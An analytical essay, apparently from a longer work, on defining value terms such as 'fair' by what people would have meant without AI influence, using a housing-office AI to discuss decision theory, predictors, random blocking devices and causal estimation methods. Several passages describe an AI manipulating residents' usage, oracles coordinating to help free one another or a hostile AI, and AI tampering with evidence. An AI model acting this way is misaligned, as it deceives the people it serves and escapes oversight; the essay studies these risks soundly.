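Ordinary language doesn't determine what "had the AI not acted" means, because the meaning depends on what the speaker holds fixed. For example, it can be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb had he been in command in the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults. The philosopher David Lewis defended an analysis in which later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis's analysis fails to produce this one-way dependence in many ordinary cases, because of how irreversible processes behave. The housing office would do better to state which reading it intends.

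Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three candidates. The simplest is to *condition* on inaction. The AI takes its present beliefs, throws out every case in which it acts, and looks at what residents mean in the cases that remain:

P(usage | inaction) = P(usage and inaction) / P(inaction)

If the AI is certain that it will act, this is zero divided by zero. If it is nearly certain, the answer is defined but may be absurd. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 means that a cosmic ray has hit her. She therefore expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Similarly, if the housing AI almost always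 campaigns, the likeliest explanation for its silence might be a flood in the server room, and "fair" would then be defined by what residents mean by it after a flood.

Many AI systems may nevertheless use conditioning by default. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and points out that many current foundation models do the same. Such an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. The paper proves that, for any policy and environment without randomness, there are beliefs under which that policy looks best, because the agent would take any departure from it as a sign of being in a bad world. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

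Another reading is to *intervene* on the action. The AI's model sets the action to "no campaign", recalculates everything the action causes and leaves everything else unchanged. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle this way. Intervention gives an answer even if the AI is sure to act. However, if someone has predicted the action, the prediction doesn't change, so the imagined world may contain a perfect predictor whose prediction is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious flaw.

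They prefer to change the *output of the algorithm* wherever anyone computes or predicts it. They compare the AI and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If we imagine the sum itself coming out differently, we have to imagine both calculators giving the different answer. But if both happen to be pink, imagining one of them green doesn't change the other. So under this reading, changing the output also changes whatever depends on the shared calculation, but not features that match by coincidence.

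A program without randomness can give only one output for a given input, so this reading requires working out what would follow from a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for doing that. Their formula requires a diagram of what depends on the calculation, and they say that inferring such diagrams from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### When newspapers forecast the campaign

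Suppose the housing AI will hold neighbourhood meetings in September, where it will praise people who queue patiently. The meetings will also recover so many missing application forms that they are worth holding whatever "fair" means. In March, newspapers study the AI's program and correctly predict the meetings. Readers start arguing about waiting time, and by September the share of residents who use "fair" to mean "by need" has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. The meetings then lower it to 10 per cent.

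Everyone can agree that the last 30 points are the AI's influence. The readings disagree about the 40 points that residents moved before the AI had done anything. Suppose the newspapers' method is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is going to campaign:

| Reading of "had the AI not campaigned" | Chance that the forecast still appears | Expected share meaning "by need" |
|---|---|---|
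| Conditioning, with the AI's beliefs from February | 5% | 78% |
| Conditioning, after the AI has read the forecast | 100% | 40% |
| Intervening on the September decision | 100% | 40% |
| Changing the program's output everywhere | 5% | 78% |

The 78 per cent is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40. Changing the program's output counts the forecast's effect as AI influence, while intervening in September counts it as the residents' own change of mind. Conditioning gives one answer before the AI reads the newspaper and another afterwards, because reading it removes the AI's doubt that the forecast appeared. This is a bad property for a definition, since the meaning of "fair" would depend on whether the AI had read a newspaper that the whole town had already read.

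The formula for counterfactual definitions matches the September intervention because it lets observations depend only on what the AI has already done. The AI hasn't acted yet in March, so the formula treats the forecast as a fact about the town.

This can bring back the motive to campaign. If the majority decides what "fair" means, the AI scores 9 when the forecast appears and 4 when it doesn't. By September it can no longer affect the forecast. But an AI that chose its whole policy taking the forecasters into account would expect 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 4 = 8.75 from being a program that campaigns, and 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.25 from being one that doesn't. Before subtracting any drawbacks of campaigning, it would gain 4.5 from its reputation alone.

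The office could avoid most of this by intervening earlier. If the imagined year starts in January with a different program on the server, the newspapers study that program in March and forecast no campaign. The forecast is an ordinary effect of the change, so the office doesn't have to reason about logical impossibilities. This wouldn't work for an editor who had guessed in December, from the contractor's record in other towns, that the AI would campaign. Changing the algorithm's output might remove the editor's guess too, but only if the guess counts as a rough model of the program rather than a habit of expecting the worst from contractors, and there is no agreed test for telling the two apart.

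### Copies and similar programs

Copies of an agent raise the same question, even when nobody predicts what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who intervenes on her own act holds the twin's choice fixed, sees that defecting always brings an extra $1,000, and defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An agent who imagines changing the output of their shared reasoning cooperates, and so does her twin, so each gets $1,000,000.

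Now suppose ten neighbouring towns share the same newspapers and television, and each has an AI that allocates flats. All ten AIs campaign, and together they lower the share of people across the region who mean "by need" from 80 to 10 per cent, 7 points per campaign. Five towns, including ours, run identical programs on the same inputs. The other five use programs from different firms, built on the same underlying model. If our AI refrained, that would be evidence that these five would too, giving each an 80 per cent probability of refraining.

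| What the office imagines | Campaigns that still run | Share meaning "by need" |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening on our AI alone | 9 | 17% |
| Changing the output of the identical programs only | 5 | 45% |
| Conditioning on our AI's inaction | 1 on average | 73% |
| Intervening on all ten AIs | 0 | 80% |

It isn't clear what changing the output should do to the five similar programs. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's "logical control" over others should fall off sharply as they become less like it, but ask how this would work. Depending on the answer, the share could be from 45 to 73 per cent, so the majority could change too.

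Meulemans and colleagues give reasons to expect such connections to be common. Developers build many AIs on the same base model, and programs trained for similar tasks may independently arrive at similar solutions. They also show mathematically that an ideal learner that favours simple explanations will always treat its own behaviour as some evidence about its environment. A world containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, so the learner considers it more likely.

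Comparing the programs' code wouldn't find all the connections. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts two simple programs that can read an opponent's source code. CliqueBot cooperates only if that code is identical to its own. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code differs.

The most workable option for the housing office is probably to list specific AI systems in the contract. It could define "fair" by what residents would have meant if none of ten named systems had run a campaign. This counterfactual intervenes on ten physical systems, so it doesn't require a theory of which programs resemble which. The office could still leave out a system that matters, but a reader of the contract could point out the omission.

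### A device that really blocks the AI

Several of the designs described earlier, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline and the erasure of an oracle's answer, include a random device that can actually block the AI, so the event is real rather than imagined. In these designs, "had the AI not acted" means "given that the device blocks it".

Even an AI that knows its own program can't be certain that the device will let it act, so the probability of a block is never zero and the conditional probability is defined. Because the block is random, it also gives no evidence about a flood or the AI's reasoning. Conditioning on a block therefore gives the same answer as intervening, which is why the device suits an agent that is part of its world.

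But the newspapers can't predict the draw, so in March they publish the same forecast whether or not the device will block the AI in September. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same effect in an agent that sometimes acts at random to learn. The agent gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. Its occasional random choices don't change what the predictor expects, so the agent learns to take the 10 and misses the larger reward.

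Demski and Garrabrant make the point with an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't be hired. Similarly, a blocked campaign shows what happens when a known campaigner unexpectedly stays quiet, not what happens in a town whose AI nobody expected to campaign. To exclude the forecast, the office would have to hold the draw in January and announce the result before the newspapers wrote about the AI. It would also need a single draw for all ten towns, or the other nine campaigns would go ahead.

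The device has to work often enough for anyone to learn from it. Suppose the probability of a real block is 10⁻⁹, and that the log wrongly reports a block with probability 10⁻⁶. If the log also reports every real block, then

P(real block | reported block) ≈ 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.001

About 0.1 per cent of reported blocks are real. In the rest, the AI ran as usual. If 80 per cent of residents mean "by need" after a real block and 10 per cent do after a campaign, the average over all reported blocks is 0.001 × 80 + 0.999 × 10, or about 10.1 per cent. An office that trusted its log would mistake the result of the campaign for the residents' uninfluenced opinion.

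The definition could refer to what the device really did instead of what the log recorded. That would be correct in principle, but with one draw a week, a real block would occur about once in 19 million years. The AI would have to rely entirely on its model of an event nobody had ever seen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle in which erasures happen only in the world the oracle uses for planning. Its users always get their answer, but can never compare the imagined erasure with a real one.

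Reports of a block are easier to trust when blocks are more frequent. With the same rate of false reports, 90 per cent of reports would be true if the probability of a block were 9 × 10⁻⁶, and 99.99 per cent would be true if it were 1 per cent. But the office would then have to do without its AI in one draw out of every hundred.

### Coordination across the blocked and unblocked cases

Blocking the AI doesn't stop anyone else from acting. What people do after a block determines what "fair" means when the AI isn't blocked, so outsiders could influence that meaning by choosing what they do then.

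Suppose a property developer wants "fair" to mean selling flats to the highest bidder. It adopts a policy of spending £10 million on advertising only if the device blocks the housing AI. If the AI believes that the developer would do this and that the advertising would work, it concludes that residents would have meant "to the highest bidder" had it not acted. Whenever the device lets it through, it therefore allocates the flats to the highest bidders. The policy costs the developer one penny on average if the probability of a block is 10⁻⁹, but £100,000 if it is 1 per cent.

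The developer would have to keep its promise after a block, when the £10 million would bring it nothing, and most companies wouldn't. But Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which a similar sacrifice makes sense. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, and the policy of hiding it would have helped her only if she had drawn a high one. Updateless decision theory recommends hiding it, and an AI that reasoned this way might keep the developer's promise.

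Coordination between the blocked and unblocked cases works because an agent in one can predict what an agent in the other would do. Nothing has to pass between the cases, since only one of them happens. A program whose source code others can read is easier to predict than a company, so its promise would be more credible.

The concern is more serious for oracles. After an oracle's answer has been erased, a hostile AI could still arise and take over the system that stores and scores the answers. It could then give the oracle full marks if the stored answer would have led people to build the hostile AI if they had read it. This would give the oracle a reason to produce such an answer, even though it cares only about its score after an erasure. An oracle that considered only the effects of its own action would also have this reason, because its stored answer would cause the reward. Only the hostile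 AI has to reason in the unusual way, by accepting a loss in one case to benefit its counterpart in the other.

Two oracles might do this for each other. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of erasure, people will read the second oracle's answer 99 per cent of the time when the first one's is erased. The second answer could persuade them to build something that rewards the first oracle, and the first answer could do the same for the second oracle. A commenter on *Oracle paper* pointed out that the oracles don't need to communicate. If an oracle gives an answer that would help to free other oracles, this is evidence that similar oracles before it did the same, so one of them may be about to free it. This makes the oracle more inclined to give that answer, although doing so has no effect on the past.

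Using a single random draw to decide whether to erase both answers would stop two oracles from helping each other in this way. The office could also stop using oracles for a year whenever it erased a one-year forecast. No other oracle could then pass on a message from further in the future, but a hostile AI that arose within the year could still reward the oracle whose answer was erased.

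## Estimating usage without AI from data that AI has shaped

Suppose the housing office's contract names the ten AI systems, the default policy and the date on which the imagined year begins. "Had the AI not acted" then has a reasonably definite meaning, but the AI still needs a figure, such as the share of residents who would have used "fair" to mean "by need". Once the systems have run for a year, nobody can survey the town as it would have been without them, so the office has to infer the figure from people whom AI may already have influenced.

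### Two explanations for one survey

Suppose half the residents read the AI's leaflets about patient queuers. In December, 30 per cent of readers and 60 per cent of non-readers use "fair" to mean "by need", or 45 per cent overall. If chance determined who read the leaflets, and reading them changed people's minds, then 60 per cent of all residents would have meant "by need" without the AI. If instead the leaflets changed nobody's mind, and people who already cared about queues were more likely to read them, the figure without the AI would still be 45 per cent. Both explanations fit the survey exactly, and would still fit if the office surveyed every resident. Without the AI, the majority would have meant "by need" under the first explanation and "by waiting time" under the second.

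Judea Pearl, whose theory of counterfactuals came up earlier, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- *Association:* do people who read the leaflets use "fair" differently from people who don't?
- *Intervention:* how would residents use the word if someone stopped the leaflets?
- *Counterfactual:* how would the people who did read them have used the word if they hadn't?

According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), the main theorem of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) is that information sufficient for one of these levels is generally not sufficient for the next. For any model that answers questions about association, there is another that gives the same answers but disagrees about interventions. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022)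 describes four neural models that all matched the same observations but gave very different answers about an intervention, all of them wrong.

If the office sent leaflets to a random half of the residents, it could tell the two explanations apart, but it still couldn't determine what any particular reader would have thought without a leaflet. Suppose half of each group says "by need". The leaflets may have changed no one's answer, or they may have reversed everyone's, with equal numbers switching each way. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because, as *Causal programming* (2018) notes, no trial can both treat and not treat the same patient. This is a reason to define "fair" by the share of residents who would have used the word in a certain way, which an experiment can in principle estimate, rather than by what each family would have meant.

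The office can rarely run the ideal experiment, which would need a whole town without AI. Every substitute relies on an assumption that the office can't fully check with the data.

### People the AI never reached

The most obvious substitute is to keep some residents away from the AI and see how they use the word. Suppose that without any AI, 40 per cent of residents would call a practice fair, such as reserving flats for people who already work in the town. With the AI, 60 per cent of exposed residents call it fair, and so do 50 per cent of unexposed residents, because the two groups talk to each other. The AI has raised the share among exposed residents by 20 points, but comparing the two groups shows a difference of only 10. If the office used the unexposed group to estimate usage without the AI, its estimate would be 10 points too high.

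Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, use the term *interference* for cases like this, in which one person's outcome depends on the treatment other people receive. If the spillover is a fraction s of the AI's full effect, the gap between the groups is only (1 − s) times the full effect. The office sees a gap of 10 points, so the full effect is 10/(1 − s):

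| Spillover as a share of the full effect | Full effect | Share calling the practice fair without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 50% |
| 50% | 20 points | 40% |
| 60% | 25 points | 35% |
| 80% | 50 points | 10% |

Large spillovers aren't unusual. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) reports one that was roughly 60 to 80 per cent as large as the primary effect. With the same survey results, a spillover in that range would put the figure without AI at 35 down to 10 per cent.

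A better experiment, called a *randomised saturation design*, varies the share of residents who use the AI from town to town. Researchers assign each town a share, then choose which residents to expose at random. Suppose 50 per cent of unexposed residents call the practice fair in towns where half the population uses the AI, and 45 per cent do in towns where a quarter uses it. If the relationship is linear, 40 per cent would call it fair in a town with no users.

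Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, developed tests of whether each person's spillover stays below a limit that the researcher sets in advance. The office may find a limit such as "no more than 15 points" easier to defend than an exact number. If spillovers only raise the share, this limit would put the share without AI between 35 and 50 per cent. The tests can reject a limit that is too low, but failing to reject a limit doesn't prove that it is right.

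This assumes that the AI's influence doesn't spread between towns. If residents everywhere read the same websites, and AI use elsewhere has raised the figure by 5 points in every town, the straight line ends at 45 instead of 40, and nothing in the experiment's data reveals the error.

### Projecting from older texts

Texts from before the AI can't contain its influence, so the office could measure how usage was changing then and project the trend forward. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, did this for individual words in 14 million biomedical abstracts. They projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and compared the projection with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected, and the share of abstracts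 containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected.

Two years is a short projection, and small errors in the slope matter more the further the line runs. Suppose the office estimates the yearly change in the share of residents who call a practice fair with a standard error of 0.3 points. After ten years, the 95 per cent margin from the slope alone is

1.96 × 0.3 × 10 ≈ 5.9

or about ±6 points. After two years it would have been about ±1, and after twenty-five it will be about ±15. If the projection for year ten is 47 per cent, the range runs from 41 to 53, and the office doesn't know which side the majority would have been on.

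These margins also assume that the trend would have continued. Kobak and colleagues' own data show how badly that assumption can fail. During the Covid pandemic, words such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus" rose far above their projections, some to more than a thousand times the expected frequency. It is obvious from these words that the pandemic caused the rise, rather than a chatbot. But if residents began to use "fair" differently in a year that brought both a new AI and a recession, we couldn't tell from the word which was responsible.

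#### Concept creep

Value terms were changing long before chatbots. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes *concept creep*, the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. The word has since spread "horizontally" to new kinds of case, such as adults in workplaces, exclusion from a group and abuse online, and "vertically" to milder cases, including acts that are unintentional or happen only once. A study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 found that several harm-related words became more common and some became broader. "Addiction", for instance, became less closely associated with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming.

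A counterfactual definition should include natural drift like this. An AI told to prevent bullying in the 1970s sense would ignore most online bullying. But including the drift means forecasting it, and the forecast depends on what causes the drift. Haslam and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including a growing cultural concern with vulnerability, the rights movements of the 1960s, and a fall in violence that left room for milder cases. The widening should slow when violence stops falling if falling violence caused it, but it might continue if cultural concern did.

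If the explanation from falling violence is right, an AI that reduced severe bullying would cause people to apply the word "bullying" to milder cases. The office would have to subtract this widening too, even though the AI had never said anything about what the word means.

The office also cannot assume that a trend in one harm-related word applies to another. Haslam and colleagues report a meta-analysis of psychiatric diagnosis across successive editions of the standard American manual, which found no general loosening of the criteria. Some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, expanded, but others did not.

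### Building a comparison town

A *synthetic control* uses other places to estimate what would have happened in a treated place without the intervention. In the standard procedure, which Di Stefano and Mellace (2024) explain in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, researchers mix several untreated places, called *donors*, in the proportions that best match the treated place before the intervention. They then follow the same mixture afterwards and take its difference from the treated place as the effect. If a recession changes usage everywhere, it changes the mixture too, so the office wouldn't attribute that change to the AI.

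The method assumes that the intervention didn't affect the donors. If it did, and the mixture otherwise fits well, then

estimated effect = true effect − Σ w_j · γ_j

where w_j is donor j's share of the mixture and γ_j is the effect on that donor. In a well-known study of German reunification, Austria made up 42 per cent of the synthetic West Germany, and reunification may well have affected Austria. Leaving Austria out didn't solve the problem, because the remaining countries matched West Germany much less well.

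Di Stefano and Mellace propose keeping such donors and correcting for them, by building a synthetic control for each affected place as well. Suppose 40 per cent of every town would call a practice fair without AI. The AI raises this to 60 per cent in our town and, through spillover, to 50 per cent in the town next door. The synthetic version of our town is 40 per cent neighbour and 60 per cent remote towns without AI, so it stands at 44 per cent, and the estimated effect is 16 points instead of 20. The synthetic version of the neighbour is half our town and half remote towns, so it stands at 50 per cent, and the neighbour appears completely unaffected. Writing θ for the true effect on our town and γ for the effect on the neighbour, the office has two equations:

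16 = θ − 0.4γ

0 = γ − 0.5θ

The solution, θ = 20 and γ = 10, is correct. The office knows the weights because it calculated them from data that predate the AI.

The correction requires the office to list in advance which towns the AI may have affected, and some towns must be unaffected. If AI had raised the figure by 20 points everywhere, every mixture of towns would stand at 60 per cent and the estimated effect would be zero. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) can often handle cases in which every place is affected, but only by assuming that researchers already know the pattern of the spillovers. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) shows how to detect comparison towns that the AI has affected and bounds the error if one goes undetected, but it can't supply an unaffected town where none exists.

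### Switching the AI off at random

The office could also have a random device silence the AI for some weeks and survey residents at the end of each. This compares the town with itself, so other towns needn't be similar, but it assumes that the AI's influence wears off during the silence.

An AI's influence on people's moral judgments seems unlikely to fade quickly. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that short conversations still affected people's moral ratings two weeks later, with no sign of fading. Even if a 20-point effect halved with every month of silence from the AI, about 17 points would remain after a week, and the effect would take more than four months to fall below 1 point.

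Comparing silent weeks with ordinary ones mainly measures the effect of one more week of the AI. This is the last-step baseline, which leaves almost all of the effect of a slow campaign in place. To estimate what residents would have meant if the AI had never been there, the office would have to silence it in some towns from the start, and would then face the same spillover problem as before.

### How much text and speech AI has changed

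Several studies, most of them about scientific writing, have used these methods to measure the influence of language models. Kobak and colleagues estimated that scientists had processed at least 10 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 with a language model. An analysis of more than 15 million abstracts, cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), gives at least 13.5 per cent.

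Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, get a much higher figure by combining many words that models overuse. The method can be shown with one word, "these", which appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, against 33 per cent projected without models. Only the 67 per cent of abstracts that would have lacked the word could gain it, so models must have been used on at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent, of all abstracts. With the best set of words, the estimate for whole papers is 89 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that projecting human usage becomes "more tenuous" with time, because people may copy the models' vocabulary or deliberately avoid it.

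These numbers measure how much text AI has written or edited, not whether scientists now choose different words themselves. For the housing office, though, AI-edited text is a problem even if nobody's usage has changed, because it may no longer express the writer's view. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human revisions of essays with revisions by three models. The models' revisions all shifted the essays' meaning in the same direction and often changed the writer's conclusion, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar.

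#### Surveys that AI helps to answer

A survey has the same weakness if respondents let a chatbot write their answers. In an online survey reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 per cent of participants said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, pasting and tab switching rather than relying on self-reports, as 250 people answered questions about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. The share who appeared to use a model ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific, a platform for recruiting participants, to over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm which answers a model had written.

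If a third of the answers to the December survey came from chatbots that always favoured waiting time, a town where 60 per cent of residents meant "by need" would appear to have only 40 per cent, even though no resident had changed their mind. The choice of platform seems to matter more than technical obstacles. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use on Prolific when they simply asked people to avoid it, whereas blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. The housing office could also interview people in person.

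#### Words people say aloud

Unscripted speech is better evidence that people themselves have changed. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of spontaneous conversation from podcasts. They used other words to build a synthetic control for each word that ChatGPT favours. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 per cent interval 22 to 63). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount.

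The rise in "delve" had reversed by spring 2026, when the data end. Use of the word was then 15 per cent below the synthetic control in science and technology podcasts, and 35 per cent below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer models also use it less. Avoiding a word because it sounds like a chatbot is also AI influence. An office that assumed AI could only make the words it uses often more common would mistake the fall for natural drift.

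As they acknowledge, ChatGPT might also have affected the donor words. Their experiment doesn't have this problem. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that covertly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern.

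The changes so far are concentrated in particular words and kinds of text. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers and found that language models had affected selected words rather than the vocabulary as a whole. The changes were largest in computer science, where the rise and later fall in the use of these words were also clearest. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found a marked shift in news writing, though smaller than the one other researchers have reported for scientific English.

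### Has AI changed what value terms mean?

The housing AI's goal depends only on how people apply the word "fair", not on how often they use it. A word can become more common without changing its meaning. For example, people might start saying "mug" instead of "cup" without changing their minds about what a mug is. They can also start applying "fair" to different cases without using it more often.

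Researchers who study meaning with computers usually look at the words that appear near a given word. *DHPLT* (2026), a collection of web texts from three periods, shows the meaning of "remote" shifting towards remote work during the pandemic. It also includes frequency counts, so that researchers can tell a change in frequency from a change in meaning. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) makes the same distinction in scientific papers. Since ChatGPT appeared, 13 per cent of the shared vocabulary has changed significantly in frequency. "Ensure" and "utilize" both became more common, but they differed in what happened to their meanings. Neither is a value term, and even for "fair" this kind of evidence would be indirect, since the word could start to appear near "algorithm" without anyone changing their mind about whether any particular case is fair.

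Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, come closer to values. They model one AI that learns from N − 1 people, giving each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, while each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. Both sides treat what they hear as independent evidence, so the same opinion comes round again and counts twice. If

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

the group becomes ever more confident in a false belief. With 100 people and one AI, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

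Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of this loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models, concentrating on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of those concepts in users' messages began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after each of three model updates. Overall, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures pointed to less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The comparison around updates is valid only if nothing else changed abruptly on those dates, and they call the evidence early-stage. The evidence also concerns which topics people raise, and a user who stops writing about fairness may still apply the word exactly as before.

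The best evidence about application comes from an experiment by Teng and colleagues. Fifty-three people rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgement, and others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
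|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter ratings | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient ratings | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| None (control) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion. But the group was small and mostly young people at one university, and an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to change its users' morals. Participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts also changed much less consistently, so it isn't clear whether they saw the acts differently or had only moved the point at which they would call something "extremely immoral".

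In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 participants, found that slanted autocomplete suggestions moved people's opinions towards the AI's position, and that warning them made no difference. The topics included the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But people can change their mind about the death penalty without changing what they mean by "cruel".

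There is good evidence that AI has changed how often people use certain words, and experimental evidence that it can change how individuals apply a moral term. None of these studies measured whether a whole population now applies "fair" or "harm" to different cases because of AI, so the housing office can't look up how much to correct for AI's influence.

### Acting when the range is wide

Sometimes the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. In the spillover example, 60 per cent of exposed residents call the practice fair, so plain deference would count it as fair. If there was any spillover, the figure without AI is below 50 per cent. Whether it is 40 or 10, a majority would have rejected the practice, so the AI doesn't need the exact figure. The office should therefore ask for a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

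If it does, the AI could choose the allocation with the highest expected score. But the scores of 4 for need and 9 for waiting time distort this choice, because they give waiting time the higher expected score whenever its probability is above about 0.31. At 0.35, the AI allocates by waiting time although need is nearly twice as likely to be what residents would have meant. So when the AI is in doubt, it favors the reading that is easier to score well on, even though it isn't manipulating anyone.

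The office could remove this bias by dividing each score by the maximum the AI could achieve on that reading, with the maximum fixed in advance. Each reading is then worth at most 1, and the AI follows the more likely one. It may also be able to compromise, for example by starting with families who rank high on both lists. A mixed allocation like this avoids the risk of scoring 0, and if it achieves 70 per cent of the maximum on either reading, it is the better choice whenever the AI is less than 70 per cent sure which reading is right.

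Somebody has to supply those probabilities, which creates a new opportunity for rigging. Several causal models may fit the surveys equally well, as the two explanations of the leaflet survey did. As with the default policy, a contractor who could choose between them afterwards would pick the one that favoured "by waiting time". An ordinary forecast would eventually turn out wrong and reveal such a choice, but nobody can check this estimate because the town without AI will never exist. The office should therefore also fix the candidate models and their starting weights in the contract before the launch.

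The office should collect evidence at the same time, because it can't do so later. It could have residents judge a few hundred concrete cases, including the burned-out family and the wheelchair user, and ask about the same cases in later surveys. It could also keep the AI out of some remote towns. An AI with a counterfactual definition has some reason to leave such evidence alone, but the office would be wise to keep the records where the AI can't alter them.

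Even with good records, the range widens every year. The AI should favour decisions that people can reverse, such as letting a flat for a year instead of selling it. When the likely readings disagree, it should draft an allocation for a clerk to approve. But years of working with the AI will have changed the clerk's idea of fairness too, so asking the clerk lets some of the AI's influence back in and doesn't recover what residents would have meant without it. The office has to decide whether that is worse than relying on an estimate that could be 15 points out.

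## What is lost when all AI influence is screened out

Even a perfect estimate of what residents would have meant without AI would leave out everything they have learned from it. *Screening* means removing the effects of AI influence from the usage that fixes a value term. In the housing example, that influence has mostly come from a campaign or an app, and the office would gladly remove the effects of both. But full screening also removes changes in usage that happened because an AI told people something true or created something they had no words for.

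### Facts that an AI discovered

Suppose an AI searching hospital records discovers that a common carpet cleaner damages small children's kidneys. Other laboratories confirm it, and soon 90 per cent of residents say it is harmful to house a toddler in a flat where the landlord uses the cleaner. In the imagined world without AI influence, nobody has made the discovery, and only 5 per cent would say so. If the housing AI must avoid "harm" as the residents of that world would use the word, it will keep putting toddlers in these flats.

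The office could instead take the standard from the imagined residents and the facts from the real world. The imagined residents would agree that kidney damage is harmful, and the cleaner does damage kidneys, so "harmful" covers the cleaner even if hardly any of them would have called it that. Putnam's "water" works similarly, since people could refer to water before they knew its chemistry.

This helps only if the standard already covers the new fact. Suppose the AI had discovered that the cleaner makes children very slightly less patient. Living residents could spend a year discussing whether that counts as harm, but the imagined residents never discuss it because they don't know about the effect.

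### Things that exist only because of AI

A widow keeps a program that imitates her late husband. It runs on a server in her building, and moving her to a smaller flat would mean deleting it. Actual residents have argued about such programs for years, and most now say that deleting one without the family's consent is a harm. The imagined world contains no such programs, so its residents have never called deleting one a harm or denied that it is, and the housing AI has no usage to follow.

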